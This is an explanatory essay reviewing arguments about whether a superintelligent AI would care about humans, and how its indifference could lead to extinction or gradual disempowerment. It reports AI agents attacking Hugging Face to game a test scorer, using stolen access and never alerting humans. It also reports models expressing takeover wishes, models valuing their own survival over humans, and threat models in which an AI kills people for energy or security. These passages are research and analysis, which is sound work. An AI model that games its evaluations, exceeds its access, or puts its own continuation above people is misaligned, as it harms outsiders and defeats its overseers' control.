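Schmidhuber sounded less reassuring in *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*. Asked how likely badly made AI was to wipe people out, he answered, "Low for the next few months." He thought all attempts to ensure that only provably friendly AIs exist "seem doomed". He expected that once somebody published a practical recipe for self-improving AI, many users would give their AIs goals that partly conflicted with human ones. Physics and the available resources would then determine which goals helped an AI multiply, and the surviving AIs would define which values were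 good. On that account, AIs would keep caring about people only if caring helped them compete, or at least didn't hold them back much.

### Whether curiosity would protect us

Schmidhuber has also suggested that AIs would be curious about life and about the civilisation they came from, at least for a while. He has worked for decades on programs that reward themselves for learning. In one version, the reward for learning something is

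r = L_before − L_after,

where L is the number of bits the program needs to store everything it has observed, before and after it learns. Static on a television screen earns nothing, because it has no pattern to discover. A blank wall soon earns nothing, because there is nothing left to learn about it. Human history has many patterns that are hard to find, so it could keep such a program busy for a long time.

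Nate Soares and Yudkowsky respond to Schmidhuber in *Taking the AI's Perspective*, a supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. By their account, he proposed giving a superintelligence the single goal of finding simple explanations for what it has seen, and expected it to value people because they produce science and art. They argue that the AI could achieve this goal far better with machines that turn a short "seed" into complicated output and then reveal the seed.

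Suppose one of these machines prints a million bits that look random. The AI needs a million bits to store them until it learns the seed and the rule, and then it might need only a thousand. It instantly earns 999,000 bits of reward, and it can repeat this with a new seed. A novel that took a year to write might earn it less. Yudkowsky put this objection to Schmidhuber at a conference in 2009, and it seems decisive against an AI whose only goal is to earn this reward. Schmidhuber's formula also implies that people would bore the AI once it had learned all it could about them.

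In *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, Soares and Yudkowsky argue that a superintelligence needn't be curious. Chess programs win without feeling determined, and an AI could likewise test hypotheses because the results were useful, without feeling curious. If it did want interesting minds to study, it could probably design more interesting ones than ours. If it valued us as part of its history, it might keep a digital record of us rather than living people.

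This argument is about an AI that looks for the best possible source of whatever it values, but people aren't always like that. A historian who loves medieval manuscripts doesn't sell them to buy puzzles that would give her more surprises an hour, because she is attached to the manuscripts themselves. An AI could be attached to people in the same way, but then the attachment would protect us, and an AI's curiosity gives us no reason to expect it to form one.

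Soares and Yudkowsky support their view with a 1970s experiment in which Michael Wade and colleagues bred beetles for slow population growth. Some of the beetles laid fewer eggs, some took longer to grow up, and some ate larvae, though biologists had once hoped that this kind of selection would lead animals to restrain themselves. The experiment is a good warning about selecting for a single number without saying how to achieve it, but a weaker guide to systems that start by learning from an enormous amount of human writing.

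### Trading with ants

An AI that didn't care about people might still find them worth trading with. Some writers deny this because people don't trade with ants. Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, replied in her 2023 essay *We Don't Trade with Ants* that ants could do many useful jobs, such as cleaning hard-to-reach places and driving off other insects. The main obstacle is that we can't talk to them. If we could, a homeowner would gladly leave sugar at the end of the garden in return for the ants staying out of the kitchen. The comparison fails because AIs and people can already talk to each other.

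She seems right about ants, but trade also has to be worth enough to keep the weaker side alive. Economists have long known that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything. Suppose an AI can write 1,000 reports or clean 1,000 rooms in an hour, while a woman can write one report or clean ten rooms. In the time the AI would take to clean ten rooms, it could write ten reports. If it gives her five of those reports for cleaning the rooms, it keeps the other five, and she gets five reports instead of the one she could have written herself.

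But the AI would never pay the worker more than the value of ten reports for the job, and it can write ten reports in 36 seconds. If ten reports are worth less than the food she needs, she can't live on her wages. An American farmer in 1960 could still have found work for a horse, but on most farms the work was worth less than the hay the horse ate.

Unlike horses, people own property, so they could live on rent from their land and power stations even if nobody needed their work. That would help only as long as the AIs respected ownership, and an AI strong enough to take what it wanted might have no reason to pay. Trade therefore gives people some protection while an AI needs their work or permission, but that protection would weaken as the AI became more capable.

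### Whether high intelligence brings good goals

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis denies that a superintelligence would have to care about people, though it might do so because it saw that it ought to. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), he argues that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he means roughly skill at prediction, planning and working out how to achieve an aim. For example, the same skill at looking ahead would help a program to win at ordinary chess or at losing chess. He allows some exceptions, since a very simple mind couldn't hold a very complicated goal.

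The thesis is about which minds are possible. It is a reply to the claim that a superintelligence is bound to be kind, but it doesn't show that one is likely to be unkind. To estimate how likely that is, we would have to know how people will build the AI.

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argued in 2022 that the usual argument that AI could cause human extinction uses "intelligence" in two senses. The claim that AI will escape human control assumes that it has general intelligence, including the ability to think about which goals are worth having. The orthogonality thesis assumes only instrumental intelligence, or skill at reaching fixed goals. They conclude that the two claims can't be combined, because a mind with general intelligence might reconsider a stupid goal, while a mind with only instrumental intelligence might not escape our control.

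The ambiguity in "intelligence" is real, but the case for danger doesn't depend on the broader sense, which includes questioning one's own goals. An AI that was much better than people at persuasion, engineering and planning could be hard to control even if it never questioned its goals. An AI that did question them would have to judge them by some standard, which would presumably come from what it already cared about. Similarly, a gangster who reflects carefully on his life may leave the gang or decide to be more ruthless, depending on what he already cares about.

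Leonard Dung's 2024 paper *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* argues that it isn't. A superintelligence, by Bostrom's definition, would presumably be better than any philosopher at moral reasoning. But it could work out what morality requires without wanting to do it, just as a fraudster may know exactly why his victims think he has wronged them without caring.

Dung also considers an argument that a superintelligence would act morally because it would discover the moral facts. The argument assumes that such facts exist and that nobody can sincerely judge an act to be wrong without being at least somewhat motivated to avoid it. Dung thinks this link between judgment and motivation doesn't support the conclusion. An AI might predict perfectly which acts people would call wrong without judging them to be wrong itself. Even if it did make that judgment, its motivation might be too weak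 to change what it does, just as many smokers sincerely judge that they should stop but keep smoking.

In a column for Arab News, the political scientist Majid Rafizadeh makes a more informal case that high intelligence might lead to kindness. He says the most intelligent people he meets tend to be among the kindest, and suggests that a superintelligence might discover that cruelty and domination are inefficient. However, he says he isn't using the traditional definition of intelligence, and links high intelligence with seeing other people's perspectives and disliking unnecessary suffering. If kindness is partly what he means by intelligence, his conclusion may not apply to a machine that is merely better than us at everything it tries. Cruelty is also most obviously inefficient when the victims can retaliate. Rafizadeh claims only that a kind superintelligence is plausible, and these arguments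 don't rule that out.

### A mother and her baby

If intelligence doesn't guarantee kindness, developers would have to build kindness into AI. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a 2024 Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, has proposed giving AI something like maternal instincts. In Rafizadeh's description, the AI would value human well-being as a mother values her child's, even though the child is far less capable. Hinton has said that a baby controlling its mother is the only case he knows of where a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one.

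The proposal is to try to make sure that a superintelligence cares about people, even if they understand it no better than a baby understands his mother's job.

Hinton admits he has no method for giving a machine maternal instincts. Evolution gave mothers theirs over millions of years, and nobody knows how to train a machine to have them rather than just to behave like a mother during tests.

Maternal instincts can also attach to the wrong object. A reed warbler will keep feeding a cuckoo chick that has pushed her own eggs out of the nest and grown bigger than she is, because she responds to its open mouth and begging calls. An AI's instinct might similarly respond to something that usually accompanies human well-being, such as people saying they are happy, rather than to the well-being itself.

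Even a superintelligence that cared for people as a good mother cares for her baby might make most of their decisions. Babies grow up and make their own decisions, but people might never catch up with a superintelligence, so they could be safe and loved without ever again deciding anything important.

### Minds made from human writing

Most of these arguments apply to any possible mind, but today's AI systems are built on language models that first learned by predicting human writing. To predict what comes next in a novel, a court report or an argument on a web forum, a model has to keep track of what the people in it want and believe. People are therefore central to what these systems model, but a system can model people well without caring about them.

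In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) suggest where an AI's concern for people might come from. They propose that a model learns to simulate a huge range of characters, or personas, in the first stage of training. Further training then selects and refines a helpful one they call the Assistant, which is the character users mostly deal with. If they are right, we can ask whether the Assistant cares about people, much as we ask whether Hamlet loves Ophelia, and the answer will help predict what the system does.

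Some of their evidence comes from unexpected side effects of training. Researchers trained a model to write insecure code in response to simple requests, and it began to express a wish to harm humans or take over the world, though the code mentioned neither. Someone who slips security holes into a stranger's program is more likely to be malicious, so the training apparently moved the model towards a malicious character. Training on the same code did not have this effect when the requests explicitly asked for insecure code.

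Researchers have also found traces of characters inside models. In GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, a feature that strongly controlled this kind of bad behaviour was also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Models also sometimes write as if the Assistant were human. When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors".

On this account, dangerous behaviour should come from recognisable human traits such as ambition, paranoia or resentment. That makes the indifference of a truly alien mind less likely, but not all human characters are kind. Marks and colleagues suggest that a model might simulate a resentful Assistant if it inferred that people had mistreated the Assistant.

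The opposing view compares the model to a shoggoth, a monster from H. P. Lovecraft's fiction, wearing a friendly mask. On this view, the model has its own aims and plays the Assistant only because doing so serves them. If so, the Assistant's kindness would not be evidence that the model itself is kind. Another view, at the other extreme, compares the model to an operating system that runs the character and has no aims of its own.

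Marks and colleagues don't claim to know which view is right. As evidence against the strongest shoggoth view, they note that trained models usually show no coherent goals when they continue text that isn't a conversation. But another of their results complicates this. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user tossed a coin to choose between a harmless task and a harmful one, and had it continue the user's message. It wrote that the coin had chosen the harmless task 88 per cent of the time and the harmful one 1 per cent of the time. Across many versions of the experiment, the original model, before it had learned to play the Assistant, gave the two about equal odds. So the preference affected text outside the Assistant's own lines. This preference was a good one, but a bad one might spread in the same way.

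The persona account may also fit future systems less well. AlphaZero learned chess by trial and error, without any human games, so anything like a goal in it can't come from a human character. Marks and colleagues think that much more training of this kind could give language models goals that don't belong to any persona, although they didn't notice the account becoming less useful in 2025, when such training grew a lot.

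### What models prefer when asked

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tried to measure what 23 language models value by showing them pairs of outcomes from a list of 500 and asking which they would prefer. The outcomes included receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the legal right to own property. The researchers presented each pair in both orders, since a model may favour whichever option comes first.

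They then gave each outcome an average value μ and a spread σ, choosing the numbers that best fitted the model's answers according to

P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²)),

where Φ is the function that turns a distance on the bell curve into a probability. If x is worth 1, y is worth 0 and both have a spread of 0.5, the model should choose x about 92 per cent of the time.

More capable models fitted this pattern better. They were less likely to prefer x to y, y to z and z to x, and in the largest models fewer than 1 per cent of the sampled triples formed such a cycle. The researchers also report cases in which models valued themselves over humans. That is worrying, but a model that ranks people below itself can still give them considerable weight.

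Consistent answers are also weak evidence of caring about us, because a mind that didn't care about humans could be consistent too. And models may not act on what they say they prefer. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the measurement on seven newer models, with outcomes involving religions, animals, countries and policies. The fitted rankings correctly predicted about 94 per cent of the choices that the researchers had held back, but the preferred outcomes didn't work as incentives when the models were given tasks.

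The answers may also depend on the job a model is doing. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) compares models' choices in five deployment settings, using 50 outcomes that include deaths averted in different regions, sums of money and the model's own survival. It reports that models' preferences change with the setting. People also act differently at work and at home, but we would worry about a nurse who valued her patients' lives less on some wards than on others. If a model's concern for people varies like this, there may be no single answer to whether it cares about them.

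A more demanding test would change what is at stake and check whether the model's preference changes accordingly. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) does this using seven versions of each outcome, from the least attractive to the most. A model that really valued human lives should prefer saving a hundred people to saving ten, whatever else is on the list. We would learn more from experiments with real consequences, and OpenAI accidentally ran one in July 2026.

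### Agents that looked after one another

The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were supposed to be working separately on a test of hacking skills. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what they wrote as they worked. Many had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test, and they looked for a way to fool the program that would score them. About 700 joined the attack, mostly hoping to find out how that program worked. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 mentioned this kind of motive.

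The agents' behavior is easy to understand, and students have cheated on unfair exams for similar reasons. The agents also knew they were doing something they shouldn't. They often wrote that Hugging Face was outside their task, and some asked whether attacking it was ethical. One concluded, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

The agents did give a little weight to the interests of outsiders. One refused to take part, and another avoided restarting or deleting Hugging Face's machines, though it kept using the access it had stolen. A third dropped a plan to email a researcher for access to private data because it considered this manipulative. But METR found that ethical doubts "very rarely" limited what the agents did. Only a handful considered alerting a human, and none did.

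They were much more considerate towards one another. They shared discoveries that were no use for their own tasks, and some risked failing those tasks to run experiments that could only help the others. This looks a little like Schmidhuber's prediction that AIs will be interested mainly in other AIs. But people in a group under pressure often behave this way too, so it fits the persona account at least as well. The agents had the same problem to solve and could ask one another for help, while Hugging Face's staff and customers were not part of the conversation.

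METR relied heavily on other AIs to read the transcripts and says they were often unreliable, so the exact counts may be wrong. The reasons an agent writes down may also not be its real ones, as Anthropic found when it investigated Claude Mythos 5. But the agents' actions are not in doubt, and the agents treated a company's property as a way to get a better score. The investigation did not cover how training had produced this behaviour, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

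## How disregard could end in human extinction

Nobody died when the OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, because the agents could pursue a better score without touching anything people need to stay alive. For disregard to lead to extinction, which is step 6 of the argument, the AI would also have to want things that people can't live without, or want people out of the way, and it would have to be strong enough to succeed.

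### Four outcomes

An AI that gave people no weight might leave them unharmed. It might displace them, as governments have displaced villages to build reservoirs, by taking land, water or power they were using, and many people might die. It might leave them alive and perhaps comfortable but dependent, with no say in the terms, or it might kill everyone.

In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) similarly separate extinction from the permanent collapse of civilisation and from permanent disempowerment, in which people may be prosperous but can no longer influence the future. They argue that extinction needs its own explanation, because people live in so many places and can adapt. A disaster that killed 99 per cent of people would leave about 80 million, many times the number alive when farming began. To cause extinction, an AI would have to hunt down the survivors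 or make Earth uninhabitable.

### Energy, matter and safety

An AI with the goal of proving theorems needs computers, and one with the goal of making paper clips needs metal. Both need energy, and neither is likely to achieve its goal if somebody switches it off. Bostrom uses the term "instrumental convergence" for the idea that agents with very different final goals would find many of the same things useful, including resources and their own survival.

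An example shows why this might hold for most goals. Suppose an AI can bring about any of three futures if it stays on, but only one if it is switched off. If its goal ranks the four futures at random, there is a 3/4 chance that the one it ranks highest requires the AI to stay on. If staying on allows a thousand futures instead of three, the chance is 99.9 per cent. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved more general results of this kind in 2021.

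But developers don't choose an AI's goals at random, and an AI whose goal was to finish today's work and then stop would have little use for a second power station. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that whether an AI seeks resources or resists being stopped depends on the system and the constraints on it. Instrumental convergence is a claim about what would be useful to an AI with an open-ended goal, so it can't be used to estimate how many AIs will have one.

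The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded and Soares now leads, thinks a superintelligence would very probably cause human extinction. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) argues that AI won't stop at the human level, that a superintelligence would very likely pursue goals, that those goals would very likely be the wrong ones, and that this would be lethally dangerous. MIRI says that if researchers built one with anything like current methods, "the expected outcome is human extinction". In an interview for Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), Soares said that if an AI doesn't care about people and uses the world's resources for its own ends, people tend to "die as a side effect".

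In his 2023 essay *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares gave two reasons an indifferent AI might cause human extinction, one of which is energy. The AI could use plants and animals, including people, as fuel. It could get vastly more energy by surrounding the Sun with solar collectors, but Earth would then freeze. It might do both, since it would take any energy that was worth the effort of collecting.

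The second reason is the AI's own safety. People who had just built one superintelligence might build another, which could be a serious rival. Soares thinks killing people would be easier for the AI than watching them all forever.

Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who proposed debate between AIs, replied in a comment that a hurried industrial boom would be more likely to kill people by wrecking the climate. A rough calculation shows how it could. People use about 20 terawatts of power, nearly all of which ends up as heat, while Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. Suppose an AI's industry started at 20 terawatts and doubled its power use every year, drawing on fusion or on sunlight collected in space. After a little over nine years, it would release a tenth as much heat as the Sun supplies. The heat a planet gives off rises with the fourth power of its temperature, so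 Earth's average of about 288 kelvin (15°C) would rise by

288 × (1.1^¼ − 1) ≈ 7°C.

Three years later, the rise would be about 45°C, and hardly anyone could survive outdoors. The growth rate is invented, and the calculation leaves out effects that would make the warming worse, such as extra water vapour. Heat also harms computers, so the AI might move its industry into space before then, but it wouldn't do so to protect us.

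### A hole in the collectors

Some people expect a superintelligence to leave Earth alone because there is so much energy elsewhere. Earth has a radius R of about 6,371 kilometres and is about 149.6 million kilometres, d, from the Sun. It blocks a disc of area πR², while the Sun's light spreads over a sphere of area 4πd², so Earth's share is

R² / (4d²) ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰,

or about 4.5 parts in ten billion. An AI that had surrounded the Sun with collectors could leave a gap for Earth and hardly notice the loss.

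Yudkowsky replied in 2024 that giving up even a little energy is still a loss. The share of the Sun's output that reaches Earth is about the same as $77 out of Bernard Arnault's fortune, then about $170 billion. Being rich doesn't make Arnault send $77 to a stranger, since he could spend it on something he wanted. An AI that gained nothing from sparing Earth would likewise have no reason to let sunlight through to it, however much energy the AI had.

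This seems right as a reply to the argument from the size of space. Yudkowsky adds that if an AI did want to keep people alive, space wouldn't need to be large. Human bodies use about 100 watts each, or 800 gigawatts in all, a small fraction of the sunlight that reaches Earth.

The danger also depends on some AI wanting nearly all the energy it can get. Many people stop working once they have enough money, and an AI might similarly be satisfied with a limited amount of energy. Yudkowsky replies that a company whose AI did very little would build a more ambitious one, and so would its competitors. One ambitious AI would be enough to create the danger, unless the other AIs or their owners could stop it.

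### Whether slight concern would be enough

Christiano accepts that an AI with no concern for people might kill them, but thinks complete indifference is less likely than Soares assumes. He guesses that an AI would gain only between a billionth and a trillionth more resources by killing everybody. Keeping Earth habitable might delay its expansion by about a month. The philosopher Toby Ord has estimated that each year of delay puts about one part in five billion of the reachable universe out of range, so a month's delay would put about one part in sixty billion out of range.

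Keeping humans alive would take so little of an AI's resources that even a very faint preference for doing so would be enough. A trillionth of the world's income is about $100 a year. People willingly spend far more than that on protecting wildlife, treating fictional characters well and honouring gods they don't believe in. Christiano doesn't see how anyone could be confident that an AI would care less about the civilisation that made it. Even among the agents that attacked Hugging Face, one avoided deleting the company's machines, although a single agent is weak evidence.

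Soares answers that making an AI care even slightly about people, in a way that lasts as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as making it care properly. The AI might instead care about something a bit like people. He compares this to conservationists who would save a wilderness but change it so that the animals no longer suffered. Similarly, an AI might replace us with an improved version. The life-support wards in the earlier invented example show the same kind of mistake, in which an AI's faint preference for the wrong thing would not protect people.

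An AI's slight concern for humans can also be too weak to protect them. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, lists several cases. An AI that was still fairly weak might kill people because it couldn't be sure of winning otherwise. Several AIs might be competing, so that any that slowed down for humans' sake would lose a large share of its resources. An impatient AI that cared only about the coming year would lose a twelfth of everything it wanted by waiting a month. And an AI that cared just enough to keep people alive might destroy the rest of the living world and house them in a shelter.

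Some writers hope that outsiders would offer the AI resources in exchange for keeping humans alive. These might be aliens who met the AI later and liked the idea of humans. Nobody knows whether such aliens exist, and if they do, they might prefer to use their resources for something else.

### The field and the solar panels

An AI could also keep people alive because it gained from trading with them, as in the example of the woman who cleans rooms in exchange for reports. This is the principle of comparative advantage, which David Ricardo set out in its classic form in 1817. Both sides can gain from trade because they give up different amounts of other work to do the same job.

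The principle guarantees that both sides can gain, but as that example showed, the gain may be too small to live on. It also applies only if both sides continue to exist and keep what they own. Growing a worker's food takes land, and the AI might have another use for that land.

The world has about 1.6 billion hectares of cropland for a little over 8 billion people, or roughly 0.2 hectares each. Solar farms in cloudy countries average about 5 watts per square metre over the year, and those in sunny places can more than double that. Even at the lower figure, one person's share of the land would supply

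2,000 m² × 5 W/m² = 10,000 W,

or 10 kilowatts. The food a person eats provides about 120 watts, so panels would get about 80 times as much energy from the field.

Ten kilowatts would run about seven AI chips of a kind common in 2025, including their servers and cooling. Rented at $2 an hour each, the chips would bring in about $120,000 a year, but much of that would cover the cost of the hardware. The electricity itself would sell for about $6,000 a year at 7 cents per kilowatt-hour. The world's output per person is about $14,000 a year. At today's prices, it isn't clear whether a typical worker could outbid the chips' owner for the field, though a poor farmer probably couldn't. In practice, people seldom have to compete with chip owners for land, because there is plenty of desert and other land for solar panels.

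The comparison would get worse for people as AI became more efficient. Suppose an AI could do a person's job on 100 watts, about what a human body uses. The field would then power a hundred such AIs. Nobody would pay the person more than it cost to run one of them, so if electricity were the main cost, her wage would be about a hundredth of the rent on her field. She would starve on that wage, even though she and the AI could both still gain from trade.

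Better technology would also make people cheaper to feed. If factories could turn electricity into food at 20 per cent efficiency, a person would need 600 watts instead of 10 kilowatts. Her wage would still cover only a sixth of that, but a very small pension would make up the difference. She would live only if someone wanted to pay it, or if she still owned something and could collect rent.

### Making peace pay

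Trade might still prevent a war while AIs and people need each other. In a 2024 paper, *AI Rights for Human Safety*, the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein proposed giving advanced AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. Their argument is mainly about human safety and doesn't depend on whether AIs have feelings.

At present, an AI can't own anything, and its company can switch it off or retrain it whenever it likes. An AI with goals of its own would have little to lose by attacking first, and people who understood this would have a reason to strike before it did. Salib and Goldstein compare this to the prisoner's dilemma, a standard problem in game theory. With invented numbers, and people's result given first, it might look like this:

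| | AI keeps the peace | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **People keep the peace** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **People attack** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1 each instead of the 3 they would get from peace. Now suppose contracts and property let them trade, which adds 4 to each side's payoff as long as there is peace. Peace then gives each side 7, and neither gains by attacking a peaceful partner. They still need some trust, because a side that expects an attack does better by attacking too.

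The weakness of this argument is its assumption that trade adds 4 to the AI's payoff from peace. If people's work and knowledge became nearly worthless to the AI, trade might add only 0.1. The AI would then get 3.1 from peace and 5 from a successful attack. Rights are therefore most useful while the two sides are fairly evenly matched, which may be when Greenblatt's weaker AIs would otherwise find it useful to kill people. Rights could also speed up a different danger, since AIs that can own property can come to own most of it.

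### The slow route

People could lose control without any AI attacking them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people partly because they need people. Workers receive about 60 per cent of America's national income, and consumers account for about 70 per cent of its spending. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and even a dictator needs police who will follow orders. People can strike, refuse to cooperate or rebel, so those in charge have to keep them reasonably content.

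If AIs could do all these jobs better and more cheaply, competition would push companies and governments to use them. A firm that kept people in charge would lose business, and a country that did so might fall behind its rivals. People would gradually lose the power that came from being needed, including the power to stop the process, even if each replacement was sensible and each AI did what its owner asked. A company that profited from replacing its workers could spend some of the money lobbying against limits on AI.

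Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but have less and less say in what happens. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to get food, land and energy because AIs outbid them. Supply chains for things that only humans need could decay because they would bring little profit. Kulveit and colleagues think this could plausibly end in human extinction.

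Opacity matters more on the slow route than on the fast one. An AI can seize a power station whether or not people understand it, but citizens can hardly object to a decision if they can't find out the reasons for it. Kulveit and colleagues expect AIs to draft laws too complicated for people to follow without an AI's help, and officials to rely on one set of AIs to review another. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) adds that institutions treat human judgment as an expensive source of delay. Each time they bypass it, people get less practice, until nobody has the expertise or standing to challenge the AI, though people might still have votes that give them little influence.

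A mild version of this has already happened with much simpler software. In the 2010s, the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly based on a program's risk scores for their claims. Parents couldn't find out why the program had flagged them, and the officials handling their cases often didn't know either. But journalists, lawyers and members of parliament exposed the scandal, and the government resigned over it in January 2021.

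Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment for leaving out this kind of resistance. He says they include feedback that makes things worse but none that slows the process, so they depict society sliding towards disaster without serious opposition. History suggests that people would organise, fight over AI and sometimes change its course. He expects the anticipation of very powerful AI to cause upheaval, perhaps before the AI itself does.

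He seems right that the slide is unlikely to be smooth, but resistance may weaken as people's work becomes less necessary. Hollywood's writers won limits on the use of AI after a long strike in 2023 because the studios needed them. Kulveit and colleagues describe a world in which the studios would no longer need writers. They also expect AI to help governments predict protests and break them up.

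*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* asks why it would be bad to hand decisions to AIs that share our aims. People are often selfish and incompetent, and an AI might run a hospital or a tax system far better. Dependence isn't always harmful, but this argument assumes that the AI gives weight to people, contrary to step 5. The essay also asks why people couldn't respond to each problem as it appeared. They probably could at first, but they would find it harder after a generation in which nobody had learned how the systems worked.

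Kulveit and colleagues support their case with the example of rentier states, which get most of their revenue from oil or other natural resources and depend less on taxing their citizens. *Position* (2026), which proposes a tax on AI computing, goes further and says that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That isn't true of Saudi Arabia or Oman, where oil money has paid for schools, hospitals and many government jobs. Their citizens have little say in how they are governed, but the state mostly looks after them. Norway was a strong democracy before it found oil and has remained one.

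These cases make it plausible that people would lose influence once governments stopped needing them. They are much weaker evidence that people would die, although every oil state still needs human police and soldiers, and an AI-run state might not. The proposed tax could keep people fed, but Kulveit and colleagues warn that the state gains more power over people who rely on it for income.

### Hawking's cat and the emus

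Maciej Cegłowski, a web developer, doubts the whole chain of reasoning. In *Superintelligence* (Idle Words, 2016), the text of a talk about Bostrom's book, he argues that intelligence isn't the same as power. He says that Stephen Hawking could have studied his cat for years and still not persuaded it to get into its carrier, and that Australian soldiers with machine guns lost to emus in the 1930s.

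These cases show that even a clever planner's plan can fail. Still, most cats do end up at the vet, because their owners shut the door first and fetch a towel. The emus' victory was also temporary, since hunters claimed bounties on more than 57,000 of them in six months of 1934. In the 19th century, settlers without machine guns or any particular plan had already wiped out the small emus of King Island and Kangaroo Island, which had nowhere else to go.

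In 2016, Cegłowski objected that an AI would start out on a server and have to talk people into helping it. That objection is weaker now that companies give AIs tools, internet access and the ability to run code. The agents that attacked Hugging Face didn't need to persuade anyone. But killing everyone would be far harder than breaking into a company, because it would take factories, weapons or laboratories that still depend on human workers.

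He also doubts that a very intelligent AI would want to conquer anything. He argues that complex minds probably have complex motives, and says the cleverest person he ever met spent his time smoking cannabis and playing World of Warcraft. This undermines the idea that every superintelligence would be ambitious. The argument is weaker if there are many AIs, because one ambitious AI could do the damage. Complex motives also haven't stopped people from clearing gorillas' forests.

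Cegłowski opens with the physicists who wondered in 1945 whether the first atomic bomb might set fire to the atmosphere. They understood nuclear reactions well enough to trust their calculation that it wouldn't. He contrasts this with arguments about superintelligence, which rest on vague terms and unproven assumptions. That is a good reason to distrust anyone who is sure of extinction, but it also means nobody can offer the kind of reassurance the physicists had.

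### Estimates

The published numbers are all guesses, and they are estimates of different things. MIRI quotes Hinton as putting the chance that AI wipes out humanity within 20 years at 10 per cent. A figure like that allows for the possibility that AIs never take over, whereas Step 6 is about what would happen if they did.

For that question, Christiano puts the chance of billions of deaths at about 50 per cent. Greenblatt estimates a 25 per cent chance of extinction, and expects about half of all people to die on average. He breaks the extinction figure down by cause. Industrial expansion contributes about 15 percentage points, fighting during or around the takeover about 5, and AIs that actively want to kill people or change them beyond recognition about 4. If people don't go extinct, he expects about 35 per cent of them to die, which gives an overall average of

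0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.51.

He calls these notes low-effort and very speculative. He counts people as dead if an AI rewires their minds against their will, so his "extinction" could include a world where many human bodies are still alive. His definition of "takeover" covers AIs seizing power but not acquiring it through honest trade, so his estimate leaves out much of the slow route.

Most of the disagreement is over how likely AIs are to have at least a slight reason to keep people alive. Greenblatt puts the chance at about 85 per cent, counting both the AIs' own reasons and payment by someone else, and thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that a slight reason would be enough. Together these give people about a 68 per cent chance of surviving the industrial expansion, before he makes some smaller adjustments. One reader of his notes accepts the reasoning but puts the chance of a slight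 reason at no more than 10 to 15 per cent, which lowers the 68 per cent to about 10.
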